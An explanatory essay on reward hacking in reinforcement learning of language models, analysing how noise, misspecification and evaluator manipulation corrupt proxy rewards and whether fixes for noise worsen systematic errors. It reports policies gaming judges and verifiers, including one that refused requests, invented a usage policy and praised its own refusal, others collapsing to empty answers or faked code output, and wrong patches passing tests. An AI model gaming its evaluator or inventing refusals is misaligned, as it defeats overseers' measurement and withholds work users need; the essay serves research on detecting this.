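# Do Fixes for Noisy Rewards Worsen Systematic Reward Errors or Evaluator Manipulation?

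## How proxy rewards are built, optimized and checked

Developers train many AI systems, particularly language models, by reinforcement learning. The system produces a response, the response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, such as a correct or helpful answer, and it is rarely a perfect one. A system can therefore get a high score without doing what the developers want, which researchers call reward hacking. Scores go wrong for several reasons, and researchers have usually designed each fix to address one of them. A fix for one kind of error may reduce the others, leave them unchanged, hide them or make them worse.

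Averaging several evaluators' scores reduces their unrelated errors but not a bias they share. Suppose five teachers mark the same long essay out of 100, and each mark is typically off by about 5 points because teachers are sometimes tired or generous. If these errors are unrelated, averaging the five marks reduces the typical error to 5/√5, or about 2.2 points. But if all five teachers also give long essays 4 extra points, the average includes all 4. Adding twenty more teachers with the same preference would reduce the random error to 1 point but leave the 4-point bias unchanged. The spread of the marks wouldn't reveal this bias, because it raises every mark by the same amount.

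The same thing happens with reward models, which are neural networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives two real chatbot replies as examples. A single reward model scored the first reply as good even though it was off-topic, and combining several models reduced the error. The second reply is long-winded and doesn't answer the question, but every model in the group scored it as good.

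The policy is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The true reward is the quality the designers intend. They usually can't observe it directly, so they optimize a proxy reward. The evaluator is whatever produces that proxy. The proxy can be wrong because limited or mislabeled data made it noisy, because it consistently rewards the wrong thing, or because the policy has learned to exploit the evaluator. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic evaluators and found that researchers had tested most fixes against only one kind of error.

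### Where the score comes from

Most reward models start from comparisons. A labeler reads a prompt *x* and two responses and picks the better one, and the developers collect many such choices. To turn choices into scores they use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives each response a hidden score *r* and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

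$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a three-point lead about 95%. The network that learns *r* is usually a language model with one small extra layer that outputs a single number (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₍c₎) − *r*(*x*, *y*₍r₎)) over the collected pairs, where *y*₍c₎ is the response the labeler chose and *y*₍r₎ is the one the labeler rejected.

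This formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the fit. This is harmless with one reward model, but several models may each have a different constant, which would make the minimum or median of their scores meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

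The formula also accounts for inconsistent labelers but not for consistently mistaken ones. If 73% of labelers pick the longer of two equally good answers, the best-fitting model scores the longer answer one point higher. More labels from the same people make the estimate of that gap more precise but don't remove it.

A language-model judge doesn't need the comparisons. Developers give a language model instructions, the prompt and one or two responses, and ask for a verdict. Lambert reprints an early judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which includes instructions to ignore the length and order of the responses. Its writers evidently expected both biases. Some developers use a rubric to split the verdict into parts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), each prompt has its own weighted criteria, the judge marks each criterion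 as met or unmet, and the reward is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight.

When a task has a checkable answer, a program can score it. The program extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key, or runs the submitted code against a suite of tests, and returns 1 or 0. These programmatic verifiers make mistakes, so their scores can differ from the true reward. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based math checkers almost never accept a wrong answer but reject roughly 7 to 14% of correct ones on average. Test suites tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong solutions. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong and still passed. What counts as an error also depends on what the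 designers mean by "correct". If they care about valid reasoning, rewarding a right answer that follows from a flawed argument is an error.

### Optimizing the score

The simplest way to use a proxy reward is best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights. A larger *n* means stronger optimization. Researchers usually measure this strength by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution over responses and the old one. This is the average, over responses from the new distribution, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old probability. For best-of-*n*, the usual formula is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is strictly an upper bound. It gives 1.8 for *n* = 16 and 5.9 for *n* = 1,000. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman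 and Hilton (2022) needed *n* = 60,000 to reach about 10.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and can take it much further from where it started. The standard objective rewards a high score and charges for distance:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

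Here *D* is the collection of prompts, π₍ref₎ is the reference policy (normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage), and β is the price of moving away from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the charge: it keeps the policy near the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective has an exact solution:

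$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving the second formula for *r* and substituting the result into the first turns the objective for each prompt into β log *Z*(*x*) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the optimum.

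Suppose the reference policy gives a padded answer 1% of the time and a plain one 99% of the time, and the proxy scores the padded answer 2 points higher. With β = 1, the odds of padding rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the padded answer's share rises to 7%. With β = 0.25, the factor is e⁸, nearly 3,000, and the share rises to 97%. If the proxy equals the true reward plus an error, the exponential splits into one factor for each, so a 2-point error changes the odds exactly as much as a 2-point difference in true reward.

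Rafailov and colleagues also rearranged the formula so that an implied reward can be calculated from any policy. Their method trains the policy directly on preference pairs, so the proxy reward is implicit in the policy and no separate reward model is needed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, kept the reward model but removed the distance penalty by setting β to zero, after finding that the penalty brought no improvement.

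In practice, training only moves toward the optimum, by repeatedly sampling responses and making small adjustments to the weights. A common method, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each one's group-relative advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This method doesn't need a second network to estimate the expected reward.

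### Catching reward hacking when the true reward is hidden

The proxy reward rises during training whether the policy is improving or exploiting errors in the proxy, so experimenters need a second measurement. Gao and colleagues found human labels too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a large reward model in place of human labelers. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, compared pairs of responses and produced 100,000 preference labels. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimized a policy against one proxy at a time, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls, the policy is hacking the proxy.

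Much later work copies this design, so its limitations matter. The gold model always labeled the response it scored higher as preferred, so the labels contained no random errors, and anyone who wants to study label noise has to add it. A more serious limitation is that the gold model's scores count as correct by definition, even when they overrate a response. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can also depart from what people intend, and that their setup can't capture this.

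The usual alternative is a held-out judge, one not used in training, but a larger judge isn't necessarily independent. Eisenstein and colleagues first evaluated their policies with a reward model larger than the ones used in training. Because it was trained on the same preference data, they worried that it would share the smaller models' errors. They therefore also used a general-purpose language model that wasn't trained on that data to compare responses in both orders. They found more reward hacking with this model than with the larger reward model.

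Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy against a fairly weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regrade its responses. At each checkpoint they took the rubric criteria for which the weak judge had just begun to give credit and measured what share all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% over training. Since a criterion counts only when all three reject it, these figures are probably too low, if anything. The panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. That is good agreement, but it doesn't make the panel's grades ground truth, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't treat them as such. A panel that grades by the rubric also misses whatever the rubric leaves out. Even after training with a much stronger judge, graders who used the rubric preferred the trained model,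 while graders who worked without it preferred the model from before training.

A gold model is itself a proxy, and a policy can hack it without training against it. The clearest example comes from Liu and colleagues, who repeated the gold design with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained policies against small judges that reason before they score, and the gold judge gave these policies very high marks. When they read the outputs, they found that one policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and append a note praising the refusal. This strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the 8-billion-parameter model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

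Checks against exact answers are harder to fool. For math problems, an experimenter can train a policy on a flawed evaluator and also track whether the policy's answers are correct. Gupta and Joshi recommend that every study report such a reference reward next to the training reward. But answer keys can also contain mistakes, as do 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used coding benchmark.

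Experimenters can also plant the error themselves, so that they know in advance what to look for. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed for injecting chosen biases into a judge. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps.

The remaining option is to have people do the checking, but they are slow and expensive and sometimes err in the same direction as the models. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

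### Effects on errors a fix does not target

If a check is independent enough, researchers can use it to compare two training runs, one with a fix and one without, that start from the same policy and use the same amount of optimization. The fix can have four possible effects on an error it does not target.

The fix may reduce the damage the error does, so that the policy ends with a higher true reward. It may have no effect on the error. It may hide the error by shrinking or removing warning signs, such as disagreement among evaluators or a gap between the proxy and a held-out judge, while the damage stays the same. Or it may make the error worse, so that the true reward ends up lower than it would have been without the fix. The true reward can be the same whether the fix hides the error or has no effect on it, so telling these two cases apart requires tracking the warning signs as well as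 the true reward.

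## Three sources of reward error and what each does to training

Researchers have to tell reward errors apart before they can find out what a fix does to the errors it doesn't target. Everyday metrics show some of the differences. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe a model that predicted strokes from medical records. Several of its best predictors, such as a colonoscopy or a benign breast lump, made no sense as risk factors. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, taken the tests and received the billing code for a stroke, rather than who had had one. As a result, the model had mostly learned to recognize people who use a lot of health care, and more records of the same kind would not have corrected that mistake.

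They also describe English hospitals that had to meet targets for emergency waiting times. Some hospitals canceled operations to free up staff for the emergency room, and some kept patients waiting in queued ambulances. Officially, 90% of patients waited less than four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had. Waiting time was a reasonable measure until hospitals began changing what they did to meet the target.

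### Splitting the error into parts

The proxy reward for a response can be written as the true reward plus two errors:

$$\hat r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon(x,y)$$

Here *r̂* is the proxy reward, *r*\* is the true reward, *b* is misspecification and ε is noise error. Suppose the developers repeatedly collect the same amount of new data from the same kinds of people and prompts, and train a new reward model each time. The noise error is the difference between one model's score and the average score of all these models, so it varies from model to model and averages to zero. The misspecification is the difference between that average and the true reward. For example, if a padded answer deserves 2 points and five retrained models give it 4.4, 4.7, 5.0, 5.3 and 5.6, the average is 5. The misspecification is then 3 points, and the last model has a noise error of 0.6.

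Unlimited data of the same kind would remove noise error but not misspecification. This test usually agrees with the redraw test, but not always. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A model trained on a fresh set of 1,000 comparisons would probably be about as bad, so the error would look systematic on the redraw test even though it comes from too little data rather than misspecification.

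Evaluator manipulation enters the sum through the policy rather than as a separate term, because training changes which responses the evaluator scores. To test for it, developers can hold the evaluator fixed and compare its average error on the policy's responses before and after training. If the average error has grown, the policy has moved toward responses that the evaluator overrates. A policy that can edit its own test files can also change *r̂* itself.

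Some growth is almost unavoidable. Take the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, and write *e* = *b* + ε for the total error and θ = 1/β for the strength of optimization. Differentiating the averages under that policy gives

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[e] = \mathrm{Var}(e) + \mathrm{Cov}(e, r^*), \qquad \frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[r^*] = \mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Cov}(e, r^*)$$

If the errors are unrelated to true quality, the covariance is zero and both averages grow. When the error and the true reward also have equal variance, half of each gain in the proxy reward is a gain in true reward. The true reward falls only if the covariance is below −Var(*r*\*), which means the evaluator strongly overrates responses that are mostly bad. Noise error and misspecification can both meet this condition, so an error's origin doesn't determine how much harm it does. An error can also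 be both misspecification and a target of manipulation.

### Noise that averages out and noise that doesn't

The effect of noise depends on when it enters. Suppose a policy produces 1,000 equally good responses, and each score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be about 3.2 points too high on average. If the noise is new each time the evaluator scores a response, as it may be when a language-model judge samples its verdict, the top-scoring response will on average have no advantage when scored again. Over a long training run, each type of response gets many scores, so the errors largely cancel.

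If the noise came from labelers' random slips in the reward model's training data, rather than from the scoring itself, the error would persist. The trained network is a fixed function, so it overrates the winning response by the same 3.2 points every time. Scoring the response again doesn't remove the error, and a policy that learns to produce that response will collect the extra points for the rest of training. Although the slips were random, a policy can exploit the resulting error in the same way as a misspecification.

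Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested reward models that had different error rates and whose errors stayed fixed during policy training. They trained a reward model on 38,500 pairs of chatbot answers, kept versions that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate, and trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B against each. GPT-4o compared the policies' answers to 200 prompts. The policy trained with the 85% version had a net win rate of only 4% over the one trained with the 75% version, but it clearly beat the one trained with the 65% version. These runs lasted only 200 steps, so the policies had little time to find the errors.

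### Errors that are hard to classify

Reward models can agree on their training data and disagree elsewhere. Suppose two models were trained on answers of 50 to 300 words, where longer answers were usually better, and their scores match in that range. For an answer of 1,000 words, one model gives 6 points and the other gives 1, while the true reward is −1. Their average of 3.5 is 4.5 points too high, and each model is 2.5 points away from the average. If these two models are typical of what retraining would produce, the error is part misspecification and part noise error. Training on more answers of 50 to 300 words would remove neither part, because those answers contain no information about answers of 1,000 words. The disagreement between the models is a useful warning, but it doesn't reveal the 4.5-point error in their average.

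The damage also grows as the policy adapts to the evaluator, since the policy may never have written a 1,000-word answer before training rewarded it for length. Gao and colleagues use length as their example of this kind of failure, reporting that in other experiments they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Tired or distressed raters can introduce either noise or systematic error. If their condition shifts their judgments in different directions at different times, the effect is noise, and more labels will average it out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what happens when it shifts them in one direction. They focus mainly on strain from disturbing material, but the same arithmetic applies to fatigue. If a fraction *f* of the labels comes from raters in an altered state,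 and that state raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall preference shifts by *f*δ, however many labels the developers collect. With *f* = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%.

A reward model that fits this shift exactly gives the favored answer an extra 0.12 points. This multiplies the answer's odds under the optimal policy by exp(0.12/β). The odds rise by only 13% when β = 1 but more than triple when β = 0.1.

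Hiring more raters doesn't remove the shift if they all work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an illustrative example in which 1,000 raters, in groups of 200 with a within-group correlation of 0.1 between judgments, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change the average shift. New labels from the same exhausted team would repeat the shift, but labels from rested raters wouldn't, so whether it would survive a redraw depends on what "the same kind of data" means. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and nobody has yet shown that strain biases preference labels.

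A policy can also find a flaw by accident. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language-model judge marked math answers right or wrong. In five of ten runs the policy collapsed, mostly onto empty answers that the judge accepted, and it locked into this behavior within about 170 steps. Random sampling produced an occasional empty answer, the judge accepted it, and training made empty answers more likely. The policy didn't need to understand the judge or intend to deceive it. The judge's flaw existed from the start but did little harm while empty answers were rare. Which runs found it depended on chance in the policy's sampling, so cleaner labels for the judge wouldn't necessarily have helped.

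### How the sources relate to Goodhart's law

Researchers often discuss reward errors in terms of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms of the law. These overlap with noise, misspecification and manipulation but don't match them one to one.

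In the regressional form, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for a high error. For normally distributed rewards and independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero, Gao and colleagues give the expected true reward at a given proxy score:

$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid \hat r] = \mu + (\hat r - \mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

Here μ is the average true reward. If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 3 points above average is really 1.5 points above average. More optimization still raises the true reward, but by less than it raises the proxy. This result depends on very large errors being very rare. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy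 scores.

Error from noise fits the regressional form fairly well, but so does some misspecification. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Measuring more players, or measuring them more precisely, wouldn't make height the same as skill.

The extremal form occurs when optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design limit. The 1,000-word answer is a similar case, and its error can contain noise as well as misspecification. Gao and colleagues think extremal effects were the main reason the gold score in their experiments rose and then fell, since the formula above cannot produce a fall. They note that noise with a different distribution could also have caused the fall. More training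 data reduced the overoptimization, which suggests limited data caused at least part of it.

In the causal form, someone acts on a feature that only correlates with the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. This is misspecification, but Manheim and Garrabrant also classify a teacher simply changing the grades as causal, and the equivalent in training is tampering with the evaluator.

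The adversarial form, in which an agent's goals differ from those of the people using the measure, is the closest to evaluator manipulation, but the fit is poor. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversaries work through the other three forms, so the category describes who causes the failure, not how it happens. The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* tentatively raises a related objection, that the regressional and extremal forms have statistical definitions while the adversarial form is defined in terms of agents. It also calls the adversarial category too broad to be very useful. The agent-based definition matters for the policies that collapsed onto empty answers, because they exploited the judge but nothing in the experiment requires them to have had goals of their own. Developers can measure whether an error grows during training without knowing whether the policy has goals.

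### Random verifier errors mostly slow training

The simplest model of an imperfect verifier has two error rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that it rejects. If the errors are random, the content of a response makes no difference beyond whether it is correct. A correct response then earns the reward with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong one with probability FPR. The difference is

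$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}$$

A verifier that accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones has *J* = 0.7. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed what this does to training with group-relative advantages. In the simplest version, the share *p* of wrong responses to a prompt changes according to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

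where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive or zero, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. If *J* is positive, wrong responses die out. If it is zero, the reward carries no information and the policy doesn't improve. If it is negative, wrong responses take over. Noise with a positive *J* changes the speed of learning but not where it ends, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". By their estimate, training with *J* = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier.

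They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the verdicts of the unit tests, with five runs of 1,410 steps per setting. With no flips, the share of new problems the model solved on its first attempt rose from about 12.8% to 20.8%. It reached 18.6% with *J* = 0.7 and 13.4% with *J* = 0, and fell to 0.16% with *J* = −0.1. The direction of each result fits the theory, but the runs were too short to show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

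The type of error also mattered. In two settings with *J* = 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when the verifier rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones, but 14.6% when it accepted 70% of wrong programs and rejected no correct ones. Rad and colleagues say their convergence rates support this result, but those rates apply to the end of training and predict the opposite order. The equation does fit the start of training. When about 87% of responses are wrong, σ is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so the equation predicts more than twice as fast learning with only false negatives.

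Lv and colleagues found that training on math tolerated even more noise. For a randomly chosen share of questions, they reversed the reward for all four sampled answers. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, which corresponds to *J* = 0.2, Qwen-2.5-7B still improved from 5% to a peak of 72.02% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50%, where *J* is zero, training failed.

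These results have several limits:

- **The KL penalty.** With a penalty for leaving the reference policy, wrong responses settle at a share above zero. Rad and colleagues show that this share depends on *J*, so more training doesn't close the gap.
- **The training budget.** Gupta and Joshi report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random flips in a setup with a fixed number of epochs, a KL penalty and no clipping of the policy updates. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the setup caused part of the loss.
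- **The starting model.** If the model never produces a correct answer, training has nothing to reinforce. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions reversed, even though *J* was still 0.4.
- **How the flips are grouped.** Lv and colleagues expected flips of individual answers to do little harm. In code experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, flipping 10% of individual rewards cost 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% of whole groups cost less than 2.

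Lv and colleagues also rewarded the same model for using phrases such as "First, I need to", whether or not its answers were correct. Its score peaked at 70.21%, then fell because its reasoning became so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer. The model apparently had most of the ability already, and many different rewards could bring it out. A high score on this math benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a noisy reward taught the model much.

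### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The policy can't learn anything about the verifier from random flips, because no kind of wrong response is more likely to pass than another. Many real verifiers, however, have predictable errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied these by planting known errors in an otherwise exact verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps each to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. At every step, the model gave four answers to each of 64 new problems. They tracked the true reward and both error rates throughout.

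The experiments compared random flips with several systematic errors. Some verifiers rejected correct answers that had a certain format or were in English. Others accepted wrong answers close to the correct one, or any response that contained a chosen word. The table shows the percentage of new problems each model solved on its first attempt.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
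| Before training | 21 | 16 |
| None | 86 | 94 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82 | 87 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84 | 80 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85 | 93 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69 | 54 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64 | 54 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 1 | 2 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly slowed learning, but the model still ended near the result of clean training. OLMo with half of its correct answers rejected was an exception and was still well behind after 500 steps. Even rejecting every English answer caused only a longer delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. A false negative pushes the policy to avoid a format or a language, which it can do while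 still getting the arithmetic right.

Systematic false positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted answers close to the correct one, the models improved and then reached a plateau. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer they gave. If all four answers to a problem earn the same reward, each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. Rewarding the word "Certainly" also led to a plateau, because the models put it at the start of mostly sound calculations. Qwen could still solve 90% of the problems within 16 attempts each, compared with 91% after clean training.

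The word "python" caused performance to collapse. The models began to write code that looked like Python, which they couldn't run, and then made up the output, instead of just adding the word to their usual answers. With 16 attempts at each problem, Qwen solved only 4% of the problems.

*J* doesn't predict this collapse. The verifier never rejected a correct answer, so FNR was zero and *J* could not fall below zero. Suppose 5% of responses use the Python style and are all wrong, while ordinary calculations are correct 20% of the time. FPR is then about 6% and *J* is 0.94, which suggests almost normal learning. But Python-style responses are always rewarded, while ordinary calculations are rewarded only 20% of the time. If training could adjust the probability of each response separately, correct calculations would gain as much as Python-style answers. In practice the network learns a general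 style, and here the Python style was rewarded more often despite being useless.

Egashira and colleagues measured whether a trigger goes together with good or bad answers. The conditional advantage of a trigger *t* is the average advantage, under the exact verifier, of the responses that contain it:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,A^*(x,y) \;\big|\; y \text{ contains } t\,\big]$$

Here *A*\* is the group-relative advantage calculated from the true rewards. If two of four answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. A trigger that appears only in the correct answers has a conditional advantage of +1, and one that appears equally often in correct and wrong answers has a conditional advantage of 0.

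They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in 5 to 15% of the model's responses before training. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
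| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With "reason step by" as the trigger, the model just repeated the prompt. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually did no harm, because the model learned to calculate correctly and used the phrases less and less. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with the correct calculations and led to a plateau, whether they were frequent or rare at the start. These are tendencies across runs, 18 of which hit a time limit before their planned 300 steps.

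A verifier with a lower error rate can even do more damage. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110. Egashira and colleagues cut such a range in half, so that the verifier accepted errors on only one side, such as 100 to 110. This verifier accepts fewer wrong answers at the start and rejects no more correct ones, so it has a higher *J*. Yet both models ended up worse than with the two-sided range, especially OLMo. They argue that errors on both sides don't push the answers in any particular direction, while a one-sided range trains the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

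Not every systematic error is exploitable. When the verifier accepted wrong responses of a certain length, the models mostly failed to hit that length reliably, and the error only delayed training. When a response containing "python" passed only half the time, the models didn't exploit the word, perhaps because correct arithmetic could eventually earn the reward about 90% of the time. A small instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it never discovered that error.

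Errors that a policy can't exploit can still harm training. Gupta and Joshi describe training on wrong reference answers taken from a model's own typical mistakes. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

The errors Egashira and colleagues introduced were artificial and their task was narrow, but the main pattern held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. They also combined two errors in one verifier, which rejected English answers and accepted any other response containing "Certainly". The rejections led Qwen to switch to Chinese, so it stopped writing "Certainly". The false negatives thus kept it from earning false positives, and training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely under the same verifier.

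## What removing noise does to the error that remains

Random noise can also protect a policy from a systematic error, because it weakens selection for everything that raises the score, including things the developers don't want. Removing the noise strengthens selection for both true quality and any remaining systematic error. A short calculation shows when this makes responses better or worse.

### The calculation for best-of-*n*

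The proxy reward is again the true reward *q* plus a systematic error *c* and a noise error *u*:

$$R = q + c + u$$

The calculation assumes that these terms are jointly normal with mean zero across the policy's responses to one prompt, and that *u* is independent of *q* and *c*. It also assumes that the fix removes *u* completely and doesn't change *c*.

On average, the response that best-of-*n* keeps scores *m*ₙ standard deviations above the mean, where *m*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For *n* = 64, a table in the online essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.344. With jointly normal terms, a response that scores *R* has an expected quality of *R* × Cov(*q*, *R*)/Var(*R*). Combining the two steps gives the expected quality of the chosen response:

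$$\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{chosen}}] = m_n\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,R)}{\mathrm{sd}(R)} = m_n\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Cov}(q,c)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(q+c) + \mathrm{Var}(u)}}$$

Swapping *q* and *c* gives the formula for the systematic error of the chosen response. The noise appears only in the denominator, so removing it multiplies both results by the same factor, sd(*R*)/sd(*q* + *c*), which is greater than 1.

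### When removing noise helps and when it hurts

Suppose an evaluator has a mild bias that is unrelated to quality, with Var(*q*) = 1, Var(*c*) = 0.25 and Var(*u*) = 1. Removing the noise reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 1.5 to 1.12.

Suppose another evaluator overrates padding, and worse answers tend to contain more of it. Let Var(*q*) = 1, Var(*c*) = 4, Cov(*q*, *c*) = −1.5 and Var(*u*) = 2. An answer 1 point below average in quality receives 1.5 points of undeserved credit on average, so it scores 0.5 points above average. Removing the noise reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 2 to 1.41.

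The table shows the averages for the response chosen from 64. A response picked at random would average zero in every column.

| Evaluator | Noise | True quality | Systematic error | Noise error | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated bias | Present | 1.56 | 0.39 | 1.56 | 3.52 |
| Unrelated bias | Removed | 2.10 | 0.52 | 0 | 2.62 |
| Padding bias | Present | −0.59 | 2.93 | 2.34 | 4.69 |
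| Padding bias | Removed | −0.83 | 4.14 | 0 | 3.31 |

With the unrelated bias, quality and systematic error both rise by about a third, and the chosen response is better. With the padding bias, the chosen response was already worse than a random one, and removing the noise makes it worse still. The change in quality is

$$m_n\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,\,q+c)\left[\frac{1}{\mathrm{sd}(q+c)} - \frac{1}{\mathrm{sd}(R)}\right]$$

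The bracket is always positive, so removing noise hurts exactly when Cov(*q*, *q* + *c*) is negative, which means Cov(*q*, *c*) is below −Var(*q*). Stronger optimization lowers the true reward under the same condition. The size of the bias alone doesn't determine whether removing noise hurts. If the bias were huge but unrelated to quality, removing noise would still help very slightly.

In the padding example, the fix also hides a problem. True quality falls, but the gap between it and the proxy reward shrinks from 5.27 to 4.14 because noise made up part of the gap. A developer who tracked only the gap would think the evaluator had improved.

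Some theoretical guarantees can mislead in the same way. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) similarly separates errors that evaluators share from errors that they don't. For normally distributed errors with total variance *v*, it proves that the chosen response falls short of the best of the *n* responses by at most 2√(2*v* log *n*) on average. Removing the noise in the padding example lowers this limit from 14.1 to 11.5 but increases the actual shortfall from 2.93 to 3.17.

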